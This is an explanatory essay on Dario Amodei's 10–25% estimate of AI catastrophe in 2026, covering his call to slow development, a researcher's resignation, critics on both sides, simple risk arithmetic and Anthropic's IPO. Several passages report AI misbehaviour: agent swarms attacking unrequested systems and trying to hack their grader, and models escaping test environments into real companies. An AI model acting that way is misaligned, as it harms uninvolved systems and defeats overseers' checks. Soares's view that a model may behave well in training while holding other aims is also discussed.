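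In the post, Amodei agreed that the public has a negative view of AI, and attributed it to decades of distrust of companies and governments. He argued that advertising that AI will cure cancer wouldn't help, but actually curing cancer would. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises. Until they did, he preferred to be honest about the risks.

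Ma points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and that both chief executives had softened their warnings about jobs. The planned listing gave Amodei a commercial reason to sound more cheerful about AI in general, but he sounded considerably less cheerful a month later.

### Slowing down

On 9 September 2026, Axios was still quoting Amodei's estimate as a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Warnings from other people at Anthropic had put the subject back in the news. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) covered one of these warnings, which came after a colleague resigned over similar concerns.

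Three days later, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down in an essay that *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (PBS News, 2026) reported on. One reason he gave was that AI had become good enough at building the next generation of AI to speed up progress sharply. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading their work.

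Amodei worried that within 6–12 months, a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Damage on that scale would fall well short of a disaster for civilisation, although he expected the possible damage to keep growing. Unlike his 2023 estimate, this warning has a time frame, so people can at least check between March and September 2027 whether AI agents have become that capable.

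He believed that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could "greatly reduce the risk" if developers used the time to work on alignment. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The following day, in an interview with Jo Ling Kent, he repeated the call to slow down and described the exponential pace of AI development as a "warning sign". CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the industry had lied about the risks for too long.

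Both of Amodei's reasons for slowing down arose after the April interview with Chang. Anyone who quotes 10–25% as his view at the end of 2026 is therefore using a figure he last accepted before the events that changed his mind about the pace of development. His estimate may well be higher now, or he may think the new willingness to slow down cancels out the bad news.

Amodei doesn't appear to have given a new figure between October and early December. In November, he objected to treating the risk as fixed, rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what happens inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he writes, people can make the risks "very small",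 though never zero.

This is compatible with a large overall estimate. If q is the chance that people make the right choices, then

P(catastrophe) = q × P(catastrophe with the right choices) + (1 − q) × P(catastrophe without them)

Suppose the risk is 2% with the right choices and 40% without them, and that q, the probability of making the right choices, is 60%. The overall risk is then 17.2%, near the middle of Amodei's range. Raising q to 80% would lower it to 9.6%, just below the range's 10% minimum.

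Amodei's proposals are mostly meant to raise q. He wants laws that require risk assessments, testing, and outside evaluators working inside AI companies, along with limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

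## Whether someone who believes the figure should build AI

Around 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He had worked at the two companies for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. According to PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic months earlier because of its reputation for safety. He concluded that no company could build this technology safely while racing its rivals and China.

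Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes him as replying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at over 10% within the next decade, a longer period than Coxon's, which had about four years left. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He considered the risk from present models low, but worried about superintelligence arising once AI systems improve themselves.

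Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also replied, in a personal capacity. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that concern about extinction rises with seniority. Marks said the companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributes the difference partly to public anger about data centres and partly to a cascade, in which people find a claim more believable because they keep seeing it. Cascades can spread both true and false claims, so the higher view count doesn't make Coxon more credible than Leike was.

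The coverage also brought back Amodei's figure. Axios listed his 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" beside Geoffrey Hinton's estimate for human extinction, a much narrower outcome. Politicians mostly cited insiders' worry rather than the numbers. According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), Senator Bernie Sanders said that AI's own builders admit the danger, and he promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister wanted an international treaty. The Pentagon rejected the warning, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

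The protest group PauseAI includes Amodei's range in the list of p(doom) values it publishes as part of its case for a halt. Other protesters have demonstrated outside Anthropic's office, where the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike in September 2025.

### Odds nobody would accept from an aeroplane

Amodei agreed with Emily Chang in 2026 that nobody would board a plane with a 25% chance of crashing. In Axios's version of the analogy, Boeing's head of safety tells passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and that the company doesn't know how to make it safe. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* uses the example of a car that might explode whenever its owner turns the key.

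These comparisons make AI companies look better than they should, because a nervous passenger can stay at home but nobody can opt out of a disaster for civilisation. Amodei accepts at least part of this complaint. He said in a television interview that he and a few other AI leaders should not be deciding the technology's future, and when the interviewer asked who had elected him, he answered "no one" (Rogelberg 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

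Whether the risk is acceptable also depends on what people get in return. A patient with a fatal disease might sensibly accept an operation with a 25% chance of killing them. Amodei often thinks about AI this way, partly because of his father's death. But the patient chooses for themselves, and most of the people AI puts at risk are not dying.

Amodei's better reply to the plane comparison is that grounding a plane removes the risk of a crash, whereas closing Anthropic would leave most of the AI risk in place, because OpenAI, Google and Chinese laboratories would carry on. So the fact that 25% is far too high doesn't by itself show that Anthropic should close. That also depends on how closing would change the risk.

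### Whether Anthropic lowers the risk

Suppose the risk of catastrophe without Anthropic is 20%. Anthropic's safety work removes 3 percentage points, through better methods that others copy, for example. Its presence also makes everyone race harder, which adds r points:

risk with Anthropic = 20 − 3 + r

Anthropic's participation lowers the risk to 18% if r is 1 and raises it to 22% if r is 5. Taking part helps only if r is below 3, and this would still be true if the starting risk were 10% or 40%. Whether Anthropic should take part therefore depends mostly on its effect on the risk, not on whether Amodei's estimate should be higher or lower.

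Nobody can measure that effect, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. The early history somewhat supports the company's argument. It delayed the first release of Claude by a few months, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime and started the race anyway. But Anthropic was small then. By 2026 it was ahead commercially, which weakens the claim that others would build the same thing regardless. A follower that stops barely slows the best available AI, but a leader with a six-month lead could delay the next advance by up to six months if it stopped.

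Every laboratory can also make the same argument. Suppose three companies each believe that they lower the risk by 2 percentage points, when each actually raises it by 1. All three will join, and together they will raise the risk by 3 points. The companies that overestimate their own good influence are also the most likely to enter the race. Coxon described Anthropic's staff roughly this way, as people who understand the danger but believe no one else will act responsibly.

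A coordinated slowdown would change the comparison, because the choice would no longer be only between racing with Anthropic and racing without it. Suppose a slowdown cuts the risk to 10%, and has a 10% chance of happening if Anthropic doesn't exist. The overall risk without the company is then

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 20% = 19%

Suppose Anthropic does more harm than good in an ordinary race, so that the risk with it is 22% unless there is a slowdown. Anthropic could still reduce the overall risk if it raises the chance of a slowdown above 25%, the break-even point. At a 40% chance, the overall risk falls to 17.2%. If Anthropic's success instead makes governments and investors less willing to slow down, and the chance drops to 5%, the overall risk is 21.4%.

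Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September 2026. The best case for his position since then is that such a call probably carries more weight from the head of a leading laboratory than from someone who refused to build anything. In July, Anthropic's co-founders and over 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Coxon wants something similar, possibly including a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He and Amodei disagree more about whether to keep building AI until governments act than about what governments should do.

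### Marketing and regulatory capture

Some critics think Amodei's warnings are a sales technique, because a product that might end civilisation sounds powerful and a company that worries about this sounds responsible. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) calls the January essay as much a marketing message as a call to action. Kahn points out that the work Anthropic does to prevent catastrophes also makes its models more reliable, which business customers want. He adds, rightly, that this doesn't make Amodei insincere, and a warning that helps the company's sales can still be true.

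When Chang raised the charge of "doom marketing" in a question about jobs, Amodei said that calling his warnings cheap marketing "is itself cheap marketing". He argued that he always discusses remedies too, but good marketing also offers remedies, so his argument doesn't settle whether the charge is true.

How the figure became public is better evidence for Amodei. Interviewers asked for it or brought it up in 2023, 2025 and 2026, and he complained about the term p(doom). If the fear were mainly for show, people at Anthropic should also sound calmer in private than in public. But Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives tone down their language in the press but express fear privately. He had just quit his job, so he had less reason than Amodei to promote the company.

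Others suspect a bid for regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to suit itself and burden its competitors. PBS News Hour attributes this view to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI. City AM's *How seriously should we take Anthropic founder's 'civilisational threat' essay?* cites an unnamed AI figure who said the plan is to scare people and then offer them the comfort of regulation. He also thought talk of future disasters distracts from harm AI companies already do, such as taking writers' and artists' work.

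Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is the most prominent critic of this kind. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei was asked about the view, attributed to Huang, that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry. Amodei called it the "most outrageous lie" he had ever heard. Anthropic said he had never claimed that only Anthropic could build AI safely, and that he wanted a national transparency standard that would also cover Anthropic. Amodei's strategy requires only that Anthropic be safer than whichever company would take its place, though that is still a flattering belief for him to hold.

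Nvidia accused Anthropic of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". Nvidia has its own interest here, because Amodei wants to stop it from selling advanced chips to China. He has compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

According to Fortune (2026), Amodei answered in August 2026 that Anthropic has supported policies that slow down the leading companies and give smaller rivals an advantage. California's 2025 law, which Anthropic endorsed, fits this description because it puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei concedes that AI tends to concentrate power, but he blames scaling, since the companies with the most computing power get the best models.

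This is a fairly good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but it is less convincing on open source. For example, a rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would be easy for Anthropic to follow, but a company that publishes its models for download couldn't comply. Such a rule might still be justified, but because it would help Anthropic, there is reason to have someone outside the company check the argument for it.

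### Too high or far too low

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the danger is tiny. PauseAI lists his estimate as below 0.01%, at least a thousand times lower than the bottom of Amodei's range. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* quotes him as calling Amodei a "doomer" who keeps working on AGI anyway. LeCun explained this by saying Amodei was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a "huge superiority complex" and thought ordinary people were unfit to use such a powerful tool.

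LeCun left out Amodei's own explanation for building AI, that it is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it. One can reject that argument without thinking everyone who accepts it is corrupt. In May 2026 LeCun also advised people not to listen to chief executives, because they have an interest in exaggerating the power of what they sell. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) shows that he was criticising Amodei's forecasts about jobs, so the remark has little bearing on the 10–25% estimate.

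LeCun's calm rests on his long-held argument that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they don't understand the physical world. Even if he is right, that rules out less danger than it once seemed to, because a model can hack into a company without that understanding. Marks pointed out that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies, although nobody had asked them to.

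Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is at the other extreme. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares said that building superhuman AI soon with anything like modern methods would be "a death sentence". He complained that people mistakenly think he is warning about a small risk. He was not discussing Amodei, but anyone who agrees with him must think 25% is far too low, unless they expect the world to stop building it in time.

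Soares argues that developers grow AI models more than they design them, and that a model can behave well in training without having the aims its developers wanted. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had children, and for most of history people behaved as though they wanted as many as possible, until they invented birth control. No one could have predicted this from early humans' success at reproducing, because they could have succeeded either by caring about passing on their genes or by caring about other things that happened to have that effect.

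He thinks the same is true of helpful chatbots. Suppose someone gives even odds to a model having good aims or strange ones. If both kinds of model behave well 95% of the time, seeing good behaviour leaves the odds unchanged. If a model with strange aims would behave well only 60% of the time, the chance that this one has strange aims falls to

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.95) ≈ 0.39

or 39%. Much of the disagreement between Soares and Amodei depends on which of these is closer to the truth. Amodei gives weight to research suggesting that models pick up humanlike personalities. Soares gives more weight to failures such as chatbots encouraging users' delusions, which their developers had tried to prevent.

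In 2025 Amodei called the claim that AI can't be built safely "nonsense" and "intellectually and morally unserious". This doesn't answer Soares, who says that people could in principle make an AI that does good things but don't yet know how. Hubinger said much the same about superintelligence.

The size of the risk matters to the decision about building AI when it is very high or very low. If the risk is 95% and Anthropic lowers it by 3 points, it is still 92%, and only a halt is worth working for. If the risk is 0.01%, a halt would delay cures for almost no gain in safety.

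### Anthropic's conduct

Anthropic has made sacrifices because of the risks of AI, which is some evidence against critics who doubt Amodei's sincerity. In 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon banned it. It also withheld its Mythos model from the public, and Amodei told Chang that this had "hurt us enormously commercially".

The Mythos decision is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Any company might hesitate to sell a tool that could break into banks, if only because it could be sued. Amodei also said in the same interview, transcribed in *Inside Anthropic*, that Mythos had greatly accelerated research inside the company. Withholding it therefore reduced the risk of misuse but may have increased Anthropic's lead. He added that Anthropic could be more cautious because it was ahead, so its caution depends on staying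 ahead.

The reported pauses are harder to judge because reports differ on what was paused. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems. Nolan writes that the companies took steps to pause training while they investigated, but Huamani of the Associated Press says they paused some evaluations, which need not delay the next model. Nolan also reports that both companies were said to be working on more powerful models, and that OpenAI had begun training one on 28 August.

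Anthropic grew very quickly. Its prospectus showed revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months and $900.9 billion in committed infrastructure spending, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). The commitments equal roughly twenty years of revenue at that rate, or about $44 billion a year. They presumably run for many years, and some may be flexible, but Anthropic can only pay for them comfortably if its sales keep growing fast, and a long slowdown would make that harder.

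Anthropic went public on 19 November, just over two months after Amodei called for slower development. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion and that its value briefly passed $2 trillion. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) notes that the sale succeeded despite public anxiety that AI threatens lives and livelihoods. Investors' enthusiasm isn't evidence that the risk is small, because a disaster for civilisation would make their other shares worthless too, so they have little reason to mark down Anthropic's in particular.

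This growth doesn't contradict Amodei's stated belief, because his "race to the top" strategy requires Anthropic to compete at the frontier. The belief is therefore hard to test, since holding Mythos back and raising $81.3 billion to build its successors both count as acting on it. A clearer test would be for Anthropic to delay an important model while ahead of its competitors, at a real cost, and let outsiders confirm that it had also stopped using the model internally.

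Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Hubinger says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for building superintelligence safely. These statements are compatible, since a company can lack a plan and still expect to find one. But Amodei has not said how capable Anthropic's models may become before the lack of a plan is reason enough to stop.
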